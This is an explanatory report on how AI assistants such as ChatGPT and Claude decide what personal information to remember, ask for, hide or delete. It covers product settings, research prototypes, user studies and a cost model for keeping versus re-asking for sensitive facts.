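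ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create or update memories. Before starting one, the user chooses whether ChatGPT may use its existing memories, and they can't change this once the chat starts. With existing memories on, someone can ask about a symptom and get an answer based partly on those memories, without the symptom being added to them. With them off, ChatGPT has only what the user types. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and ChatGPT may then use it to create or update memories.

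Claude has two settings that narrow the record. An incognito chat stays out of both memory and the chat history. A chat with memory turned off adds nothing to memory but stays in the history. Claude can find it there when searching old chats, so a fact the user kept out of memory can still come up in a later conversation. On business accounts at least, Anthropic still keeps incognito chats for 30 days or more and includes them in the exports that account owners can make.

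Users have to choose these options before sending the first message, which is often too early. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 US adults who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. Some hadn't thought about storage when they typed. Others had said more than they meant to while distressed, short of sleep or intoxicated. People in those states are unlikely to look for a privacy setting first.

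### Subjects the assistant leaves out

Since August 2026, Claude has by default not saved information about health, religion, politics, race or gender identity, so users don't have to plan ahead to keep these subjects out of its memory. The first time Claude declines to save something about them, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on a setting to include them. While the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. If the user turns it off, Claude removes the sensitive entries it has saved. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

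The rule can make Claude less helpful to users who haven't opted in. In Anthropic's example, a user must opt in before Claude will take their gluten allergy into account when suggesting recipes. A wheelchair user would presumably have to opt in too, or mention the wheelchair each time they ask about a hotel. The repeated notices may also put people off. The Next Web reports journalist David Gewirtz's objection that someone who is struggling and wants help may not find a warning each time reassuring.

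Much of what people want forgotten also falls outside the rule. Xu and colleagues sorted their incidents into 15 categories, and several are missing from Anthropic's public list, including loneliness and shame, a low opinion of oneself, conflicts with friends or colleagues, and traumatic events. Even within one subject, a user may be happy for an assistant to remember one fact (they work in tech) but not another (they are looking for another job). The incidents can't show how common such wishes are, because the researchers recruited only people who had had one.

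The assistant also has to recognize sensitive subjects. Anthropic's help page gives no error rate for Claude, but Xu and colleagues tested four models on applying their 15 categories to 1,300 messages that three researchers had labeled. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94% of the labels, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can run on a user's own computer, found 82%. About a third of the labels that each model assigned were wrong. An assistant that relied on these models would miss some sensitive facts and discard many harmless ones.

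Xu and colleagues then built Fence, a prototype that applies the categories a user has chosen. All 15 categories are on by default. When a message matches one, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user relaxes the rule for that chat. Some people who tried it found this too broad. One pointed out that a long-running chat may hold months of unrelated context. They also wanted the assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past, which Fence could correctly label as trauma and discard.

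### Forty dollars usually, sixty tonight

An assistant can also decide what to save based on how long a fact will stay true. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that does this. In a recorded session, a user whose usual snack budget is forty dollars is planning a game night. The user wants to spend "only sixty tonight" and tells Jarvis to "keep forty as my usual limit".

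Jarvis keeps a profile of lasting facts and a separate record of tasks. It adds something to the profile only if a decision model, choosing among fixed options, assigns a probability of at least 0.8 that the speaker is stating a lasting fact about themselves or asking Jarvis to remember one. The user's usual budget of forty dollars passes this test. The sixty dollars applies only to one evening's shopping, so Jarvis changes the snack plan but not the profile. When the user later asks about the usual budget in a new session, Jarvis answers forty dollars. Without the test, the newer figure might have replaced the older one.

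The same test would probably have kept out some of the weaker entries researchers found in ChatGPT's memory. "Give me bands like Nirvana" doesn't state a lasting fact, and neither does a question about a cough that began three days ago. However, the test doesn't screen out sensitive information. A diagnosis would pass because it is lasting and the user has stated it.

The profile loses habits that nobody puts into words. If a user books the same restaurant every other Friday without ever calling it their usual, Jarvis has no statement to save. It might still find the restaurant among its past tasks, because the task record also lasts from one session to the next. The sixty dollars remains for the same reason, so the test makes the profile smaller and more accurate but leaves both figures in the standing record.

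Wang and colleagues support their memory design with a test of 80 questions about earlier spoken conversations. Jarvis averaged 4.19 out of 5, and the default memory of a rival system, Qwen Audio Agent, averaged 1.45. The test measures recall, but not how often Jarvis stores a temporary condition or rejects a lasting fact. The researchers attribute the gain to Jarvis keeping what both speakers said while its rival kept short notes, so the result supports storing more.

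### Rewording a message before sending it

All of the controls above let the assistant read what the user typed. Dash and colleagues designed Attribution Shield to act before the assistant reads a message. It predicts what ChatGPT might remember from the message, warns the user, and suggests a version that reveals less about them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

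GPT-4o compared about 36 messages with their reworded versions and picked the reworded version as tying the subject less closely to the person 94.4% of the time. The researchers report this result as over 94% of the reworded messages preventing attribution to the user, but a message can tie the subject less closely to the person and still reveal something about them. The test also didn't check what ChatGPT would have saved from the new wording, so the figure doesn't mean that the tool prevents 94% of sensitive memories.

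Two of the researchers judged that 87% of the reworded messages kept the usefulness of the original. Requests that depend on who is asking are harder to reword, and "Book my usual restaurant" has no impersonal version. The company still receives the reworded questions from the user's account, so ten questions about quitting cannabis would suggest something about the user however neutrally they were worded.

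### Projects and administrators

A company can divide the record without shrinking it by restricting where the assistant uses stored entries. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats in a project can refer to each other but not to anything outside, and outside chats can't refer to them. Someone going through a divorce could keep chats about it in one project so that it doesn't come up in a letter to a client. But if they use that project to plan a trip, ChatGPT won't be able to account for a wheelchair they mentioned elsewhere.

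Users also have to keep track of how projects separate memory, because this can change. In August 2026, Anthropic described each Claude project as having its own separate memory. By November, users who wanted that separation had to choose it in the project's settings. Anyone who had already set up a project to keep a subject separate had good reason to check those settings.

The administrator setting also changed. In August, turning memory off for an organization permanently deleted everyone's entries. Now Claude stops using the entries but they are kept. Employees can't view or delete them while memory is off, and they still appear in data exports. This protects employees from losing months of context, but owners can no longer erase the record by turning memory off. Some organizations also set a retention period for chats, and Claude then deletes any entry it hasn't updated within that period,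 except in project memory.

OpenAI keeps its newer memory feature off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. An administrator can allow it, but OpenAI tells staff not to enter patients' health information when using it, because the company's contract for handling such data doesn't cover the feature. The assistant can therefore remember how a clinic's staff like their letters written, but it shouldn't be used to remember medical details about patients.

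### Keeping part of the record on the device

A company can also avoid holding the record. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets Claude read and write files stored by the developer's own application. The developer decides where to keep them, whether on the user's device or elsewhere. Claude still has to read a file to use it, so the file's contents leave storage whenever a task requires them.

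*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the record between the user's device and the cloud. A small model on the device looks for sensitive details in each message and replaces them with labels such as EMAIL_1 before the message goes to the cloud. The cloud service uses these labels in its memories and replies. The device keeps a list of what each label stands for and puts the real values back before the user sees the reply.

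The researchers tested this with three memory systems and 615 questions about the conversations of 40 invented users. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Memory system | No protection | Details blanked out for good | Numbered blanks without a type | MemPrivacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 26.8% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.9% | 37.9% |

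The numbered blanks are a fairer comparison for MemPrivacy than permanent deletion, because no system can answer a question about an email address it never gets back. The numbered blanks lowered scores by 5 to 7 points, while MemPrivacy's labels lowered them by about 1, so most of the benefit of memory remains if the cloud service is told what kind of detail is missing. On a second set of questions, MemPrivacy lowered scores by at most 1.6 points.

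These questions may understate the loss in practical tasks. A cloud model can put the label for a home address in a delivery form and let the device fill in the actual address, but it can't work out which restaurants are near an address it has never seen.

Some personal information also reaches the cloud. By design, MemPrivacy leaves ordinary tastes and habits readable, and a label for a diagnosis still reveals that the user has a diagnosis. Other details get through by mistake. The best detector scored 87% for recall on conversations full of sensitive details and 95% on more typical ones, with partial credit for details it found but labeled imperfectly. Chen and colleagues used these scores as their measure of privacy and did not try to extract secrets from the stored memories. They also timed the detector on a data-center processor, so they have not shown how fast it runs on a phone.

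### Hiding is not deleting

Most users will see a memory only after the assistant has written it. ChatGPT and Claude both let people correct an entry, either in settings or by telling the assistant it is wrong. Removing a fact is more complicated because it may be in a memory, in the chat it came from, and in a file or connected mailbox.

| Action | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: choose "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less | The chat, file or email it came from |
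| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that memory | The original chat, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | Removes the chat | Any saved memory made from it |
| ChatGPT: turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| ChatGPT: choose "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes what the memory summary shows | Past chats |
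| Claude: pause memory | Stops Claude from using or adding to memory | Every existing entry |
| Claude: delete a chat | Removes the chat | Memory entries made from it |

"Don't mention this again" is the easiest of these controls to misunderstand. Like the instruction not to presuppose a user's attributes, it changes what the assistant says but doesn't remove the underlying information. A user who chooses it after an awkward reminder will see fewer reminders and may conclude that the fact has been deleted.

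Turning memory off can mislead in the same way. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may write new memories from chats still in the history. According to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, a user who wants to remove a fact completely must delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. The user also has to deal with any archived chat, stored file or connected app that contains the fact.

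With Claude's older memory, deleting a chat also removed it from the memory summary within 24 hours. The topic files that replaced the summary remain even after the user deletes the chats they came from. A user can reset Claude's memory completely, but this permanently deletes every memory, including those in projects and those the user wanted Claude to keep.

### Whether people find and understand the settings

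In early 2026, OpenAI told users in its guide to memory, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." Zaman and Hoque contrast this with how rarely users had asked for the entries that ChatGPT saved. Users can still be in control if they review what ChatGPT saves and remove what they don't want, but to do that they have to find the settings and know what each one does.

Xu and colleagues watched 15 people try to stop an AI assistant from keeping information. All of them used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant not to keep something. Each used a mock-up of an ordinary assistant with 12 saved memories, sent a message based on their own experience, and then had to act as if they didn't want the information kept.

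Only three participants found the memory settings. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. Asking ChatGPT or Claude to forget something can remove the saved memory but leaves the chat, while deleting the chat leaves the memory. Some participants suspected that the information hadn't been fully removed. One asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant said it didn't know, but the number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

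A mock-up may be harder to navigate than a familiar app, and 15 people are too few to estimate how many ChatGPT users would succeed. But these participants had just received a task that gave them a reason to look, which people don't have in everyday use.

Many users may not know there is anything to look for. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. One participant, an AI researcher, had never used the feature. Some believed memory lasted only as long as the chat window, and one wasn't sure it existed. Others thought ChatGPT absorbed their conversations into its training. Each mistake discourages people from using the controls, because deleting something seems pointless if it has already vanished or become part of the model.

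When asked how they protected sensitive information, three students in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) mentioned temporary chats and two mentioned deleting their history. Two students mentioned disabling memory, but only after they had used a simulated chatbot that offered it.

Rules that apply automatically seem to help. When Xu and colleagues' participants repeated their task with Fence, 12 of the 15 found its memory easier to understand than the ordinary assistant's, and their median trust rose from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale. Their mental effort didn't fall significantly, perhaps because they now had to choose categories. One short session can't show that protection left the assistant just as useful, though the researchers take the good ratings as a sign that it did. The harm from a missing memory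 comes weeks later, when the user has to explain the same thing again.

Anthropic's claim that "you decide what's in it" is most accurate for the subjects Claude leaves out by default, because Claude records nothing about them until the user agrees. For everything else, Claude decides first, and users can overrule it only if they notice the entry and know where to change it.

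## When a fact is worth asking for and keeping

Settings such as incognito chats and deletion deal with facts a user has already given. An assistant must also decide which facts to ask for. Some facts help little with any one task but a lot over a year.

### What a question is worth to one task

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for the task at hand. The assistant compares the result it expects if it acts now with the result it expects after hearing the answer. It asks only if the improvement is larger than the cost to the user:

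V(after the answer) − V(now) > c

Suppose an assistant booking a table thinks there is a 60% chance that two people are coming and a 40% chance that three are. A booking for the right number is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. If it acts now, it books for two and can expect 0.6. If it asks, it can expect 1. The question is therefore worth 0.4, and the assistant should ask if the inconvenience to the user is less than that.

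The cost c can vary with what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on the same person, so a question about one task uses attention that another may need.

### Counting later uses

A rule based only on the current task will miss a fact that helps a little each time. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, call the problem of finding such facts Active Preference Acquisition. In their example, a user asks for a hotel, and the assistant doesn't know which airplane seat the user prefers. Knowing this would improve every later flight booking, though not the hotel booking.

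They define the value of a missing preference m as

PPV(m) = E[ΔU(τₜ₊₁; m) + … + ΔU(τ_T; m)] − λ·C_ask(m) − β·C_risk(m)

PPV stands for prospective personalization value. The terms are:

- τₜ₊₁ to τ_T, the tasks that come after the current one, up to the last one considered;
- ΔU(τ; m), how much better task τ turns out if the assistant knows m, where each task scores from 0 to 1;
- E, the average over the tasks the user might bring, since the assistant can't know them in advance;
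- C_ask, the effort of dealing with the question, which counts even if the user refuses to answer;
- C_risk, the risk of disclosing the answer, which is higher for sensitive facts and counts only if the user answers;
- λ and β, weights that put effort and risk on the same scale as the gain.

Suppose that asking about the seat costs 0.15 in total and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. If every use brings the same gain g and asking costs C, then n uses justify the question when n·g > C, or

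n > C / g

Here C / g is 3, so the gains from three flights offset the burden of asking, and the fourth puts the user ahead by 0.05. An assistant that considers one flight at a time calculates a loss of 0.10 from asking, so it never asks, however often the user flies. After 20 flights, the user has missed gains of 1.00 because the assistant avoided a burden of 0.15.

The assistant doesn't have to ask about seats during the hotel booking. It can wait until the first flight booking, as long as it then considers the answer's value for later flights too when deciding whether to ask.

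### A test with invented users

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 180 invented users. Each had 27 attributes, about half of which were hidden from the assistant at the start. There were 16 kinds of task, including booking flights, choosing gifts and arranging meetings. In each task, software used what the assistant knew about the user to pick from a list of made-up options. The researchers had the full profiles, so they could calculate exactly how good each choice was and what an unasked question would have been worth.

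To estimate that value, the assistant took each kind of task and multiplied the number it expected, the share in which the preference would matter, and the average gain when it did. It then added up the results, subtracted the downsides, and asked the questions with the best return, within a limit on effort per interaction.

Across 20 tasks, the researchers found 576 cases in which a missing preference was worth asking about and the question fit the limit. In 198 of these (34.4%), the question was worthwhile only because the answer could be reused across tasks. An assistant that valued questions by the current task alone learned 10 of the 198 preferences (5.1%), while one that counted future tasks learned 159 (80.3%). The first assistant learned those 10 only because the answer to one question can make another more valuable. For instance, knowing how far a user will travel to eat can make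 the type of cuisine matter more.

Learning more of these preferences isn't always better. The researchers also calculated the best possible choice of questions for someone who knew the hidden answers and all the future tasks. This ideal questioner asked about 89 of the 198 preferences but gained more than the new method did from 159.

The next table covers all 180 users over ten tasks. The net result is the total task score minus penalties for effort and risk.

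| How the assistant chose its questions | Questions per user | Task score | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Asked about everything it didn't know | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Asked what a language model ranked as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Counted the current task only | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Counted future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Ideal questioner | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

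Asking about everything improved the task score but took so many questions, more than thirteen, that the net result was worse than asking nothing. The ideal questioner got the same task score with about two. In principle, then, an assistant could serve these users well after learning only a little more about them, but 39% of the new method's questions were about preferences that made no difference.

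The new method scored 0.09 higher than considering only the current task, a difference that could be due to chance. The lead was clearer, at 0.26 over 20 tasks, among the 120 users who had at least one preference worth asking about only because the answer could be reused.

The test leaves out much that matters with real people, who may answer vaguely, change their minds or get annoyed. A real assistant also can't calculate exactly how much knowing a seat preference improves a trip, and the researchers chose the weights on effort and risk. All the results come from one small language model, Qwen3-8B, whose forecasts of future tasks were no more useful than assuming every kind of task was equally likely.

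The simulated users also refused every highly sensitive question, so the results can't show when an assistant should ask about a diagnosis. The risk term did help with the questions users would answer. When the researchers removed it from the assistant's calculation, disclosure risk rose by more than half and the task score hardly changed.

### The cost of keeping the answer

Asking about everything looks better as the number of tasks grows. Among users whose preferences were worth asking about only if reused, the penalty for asking was about 2.4 for both 10 and 20 tasks, but the gain in task score rose from 1.0 to 2.1. At that rate, asking about everything would overtake asking nothing after about 23 tasks. Given enough future tasks, any preference that keeps proving useful is worth collecting under the formula, however small its benefit.

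This happens because the formula includes the risk of disclosure only once, when the user answers, but a stored fact could appear in the wrong message, be stolen or be obtained by a court for as long as it is kept.

In *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, Krause and Horvitz (2014) distinguished between standing permission to use personal information and sharing it on demand. They subtracted a privacy cost from the benefit of personalized web search. It depended on how sensitive the facts were and how easily they identified the user, but not on how long the search company kept them.

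A holding cost would fill this gap. The extension below is this reference's own, not part of Wang and colleagues' method, and its numbers are only illustrative. Let h be the cost of keeping a fact for one month and d the number of months between uses. If the assistant asks at the first use and keeps the answer through n evenly spaced uses, the net value is

n·g − C − (n − 1)·h·d

If the user flies every two months and the holding cost is 0.001 a month, asking for the seat preference still becomes worthwhile on the fourth flight, with a net value of 0.044 instead of 0.05. If the holding cost were 0.025 a month, it would add up to 0.05 between flights, which equals the gain from each flight, so asking would not be worthwhile however many flights the user took.

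The same terms show whether to keep a fact that the assistant already has. If the assistant deletes it, then at the next use it must either ask again, which costs C, or do without, which loses g. Keeping the fact makes sense only if that is cheaper than both:

h·d < the smaller of C and g

If keeping it is too expensive, the assistant should ask again when g is larger than C and do without when it isn't.

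### A seat, a trip and a heart condition

The table applies this rule to three facts. The seat preference has the lowest holding cost. The heart condition's is twenty times as high, and the travel plan's is ten times as high because the plan reveals where the user is and perhaps that their home is empty.

| Fact | Cost of asking (C) | Gain per use (g) | Time to next use (d) | Holding cost per month (h) | Cost of keeping it until then | Choice |
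|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat preference | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2 months | 0.001 | 0.002 | Keep |
| One-week travel plan, during the trip | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 day | 0.01 | 0.0003 | Keep |
| The same plan, after the trip | 0.05 | 0 | None expected | 0.01 | Grows every month | Let it expire |
| Heart condition, for yearly travel insurance | 0.20 | 0.50 | 12 months | 0.02 | 0.24 | Ask again |
| Heart condition, for weekly meal plans | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 week | 0.02 | 0.005 | Keep |

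The travel plan is useful every day of the trip but not afterward. Keeping it longer can also make answers worse, as when ChatGPT suggested take-out in Singapore to a user who was back in California. An assistant could set an expiry date when it saves the plan, because the plan includes the date the trip ends.

The heart condition has no end date, so the decision depends on how often the user needs the assistant to know about it. For weekly meal plans, the assistant should keep the fact, because asking every week would be tiresome and the penalty for keeping it for a week is small. For yearly insurance questions, it should ask again, because the penalty for keeping the fact for a year is 0.24, slightly more than the 0.20 for asking. The break-even point is C / h, or ten months. If the penalty for keeping the fact were below about 0.017 a month, keeping it would be better for insurance too.

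Asking again works for insurance because the application form includes questions about medical conditions anyway. It works less well for a wheelchair user who wants a hotel, since nothing in the request would prompt an assistant that had forgotten the wheelchair to ask about it. The assistant could ask every user about access before booking, but most users wouldn't need the question. Asking again also avoids the drawbacks of storing the fact only if the company deletes the answer from both memory and the chat history.

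The downside of holding a fact also affects when to ask for it. The ideal questioner in the experiment never needed to learn any of the 198 preferences before the first task that used it, whereas the new method learned 92 of them early. Asking early does no harm if holding the fact has no downside and the task eventually comes. If holding it does have a downside, the assistant should normally wait for the task, because it then holds the fact for less time and never collects it if the task doesn't come.

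Existing methods for forgetting are mostly based on relevance. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule that lowers an entry's score the longer the assistant goes without retrieving it. Such a rule might drop a harmless seat preference that the user needs once a year, while a diagnosis that the assistant retrieves every week keeps a high score.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) makes the rate of forgetting depend on the type of fact so that, for example, a dentist appointment from six months ago doesn't still come up when the user asks about future plans. That approach would work well for the travel plan. But classifying facts by how long they stay true doesn't indicate how much harm they could do, and the heart condition may be true for life.

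### Who sets the price

Users differ in how much they value privacy, and the value they place on it also depends on the type of information. In *Unpacking privacy*, Skatova, McDonald and colleagues (2023) asked 262 people to imagine an app that was free if it could use their data for marketing and other purposes but charged a monthly fee to keep the data private. In one version of the question, an estimated 79% would pay something to protect their medical records, and those who would pay offered an average of £25.10 a month. For data from supermarket loyalty cards, the figures were 7% and £6.58.

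If people who would pay nothing are counted as zero, medical records are worth about 44 times as much as loyalty card data. In a second version, where people set the amount on a slider, the ratio was about 11. Both results support a much higher holding cost for a diagnosis than for a taste in food, but they don't establish how high that cost is.

Location is harder to price because studies disagree about how much people value it. Skatova and colleagues found phone location among the most valuable data in the first version of their question, but *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?* (Prince and Wallsten, 2020) found it among the least valuable in a survey of six countries. Respondents wanted an average of $1.82 a month to let a company share their location and $8.44 for their bank balance. Germans wanted $15.43 for the balance, and women and older people generally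 wanted more than men and younger people. A single price set by an assistant's maker would therefore be too low for many users and too high for others.

All these amounts come from surveys and are for sharing data with companies, not for letting an assistant remember it. They also can't be converted directly into the task scores that Wang and colleagues used.

An assistant also can't evaluate each fact separately and add up the results. Krause and Horvitz point out that each new fact usually adds less benefit than the one before but does more damage to privacy. Learning someone's gender does little to identify them among a billion people, but it is enough to identify them among two people of different genders. Storing a user's town or job therefore does more damage to privacy as the rest of the profile grows.

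In their study of web search, a few facts provided most of the benefit. They selected seven attributes, including age group and whether the user had made the same search before, and left out occupation because people considered it too sensitive. These seven provided about 1.4 bits of information about which page the user wanted, compared with about 1.9 bits when they ignored privacy.

The company that runs the assistant may set the holding cost of a fact lower than its users would. It pays for storage and may face fines or lose customers after a leak, but much of the harm falls on the user. If the company counts only a tenth of that harm, the holding cost of the heart condition drops from 0.02 to 0.002 a month. Over a year that comes to 0.024, far less than the cost of asking again, so the company would keep a fact that the user would rather give again each year.

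Advertising can turn the cost of keeping old facts into a gain for the company, since those facts can help it choose ads. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* describes a user planning a trip to Yosemite who mentioned in an earlier chat that they had booked lodging. If the user has agreed to personalized ads, ChatGPT might show an ad for hiking shoes instead of one for a hotel.

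OpenAI's Samantha Jacobson told an industry conference that knowing who a person is "matters less" than what they are trying to do, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the good of humanity*. If so, old facts may add little to what is already clear from the current chat. OpenAI still uses them, presumably because it expects some benefit.

Keeping a fact can have downsides for people other than the user without benefiting them. A user who wants help writing to a sick friend may tell the assistant about the friend's illness. Keeping that fact has almost no downside for the user and might improve the next letter, so from the user's point of view the assistant should keep it. The friend might see a much greater downside but has no say and probably doesn't know that the entry exists.

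When the user and the company ignore harm to other people, the law can protect those people by setting a limit instead of a price. Krause and Horvitz describe a version of their method that maximizes benefit while keeping the loss of privacy below a fixed limit. European law limits how long a company can store personal data, based on why it was collected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission notes in *How long should personal data be held to meet the obligations imposed by the GDPR?* that the GDPR sets no fixed periods for different types of data, so the company has to work out when the purpose has ended. For a travel plan, the purpose could end with the flight home, unless the company has also obtained valid permission to use the plan for something else.
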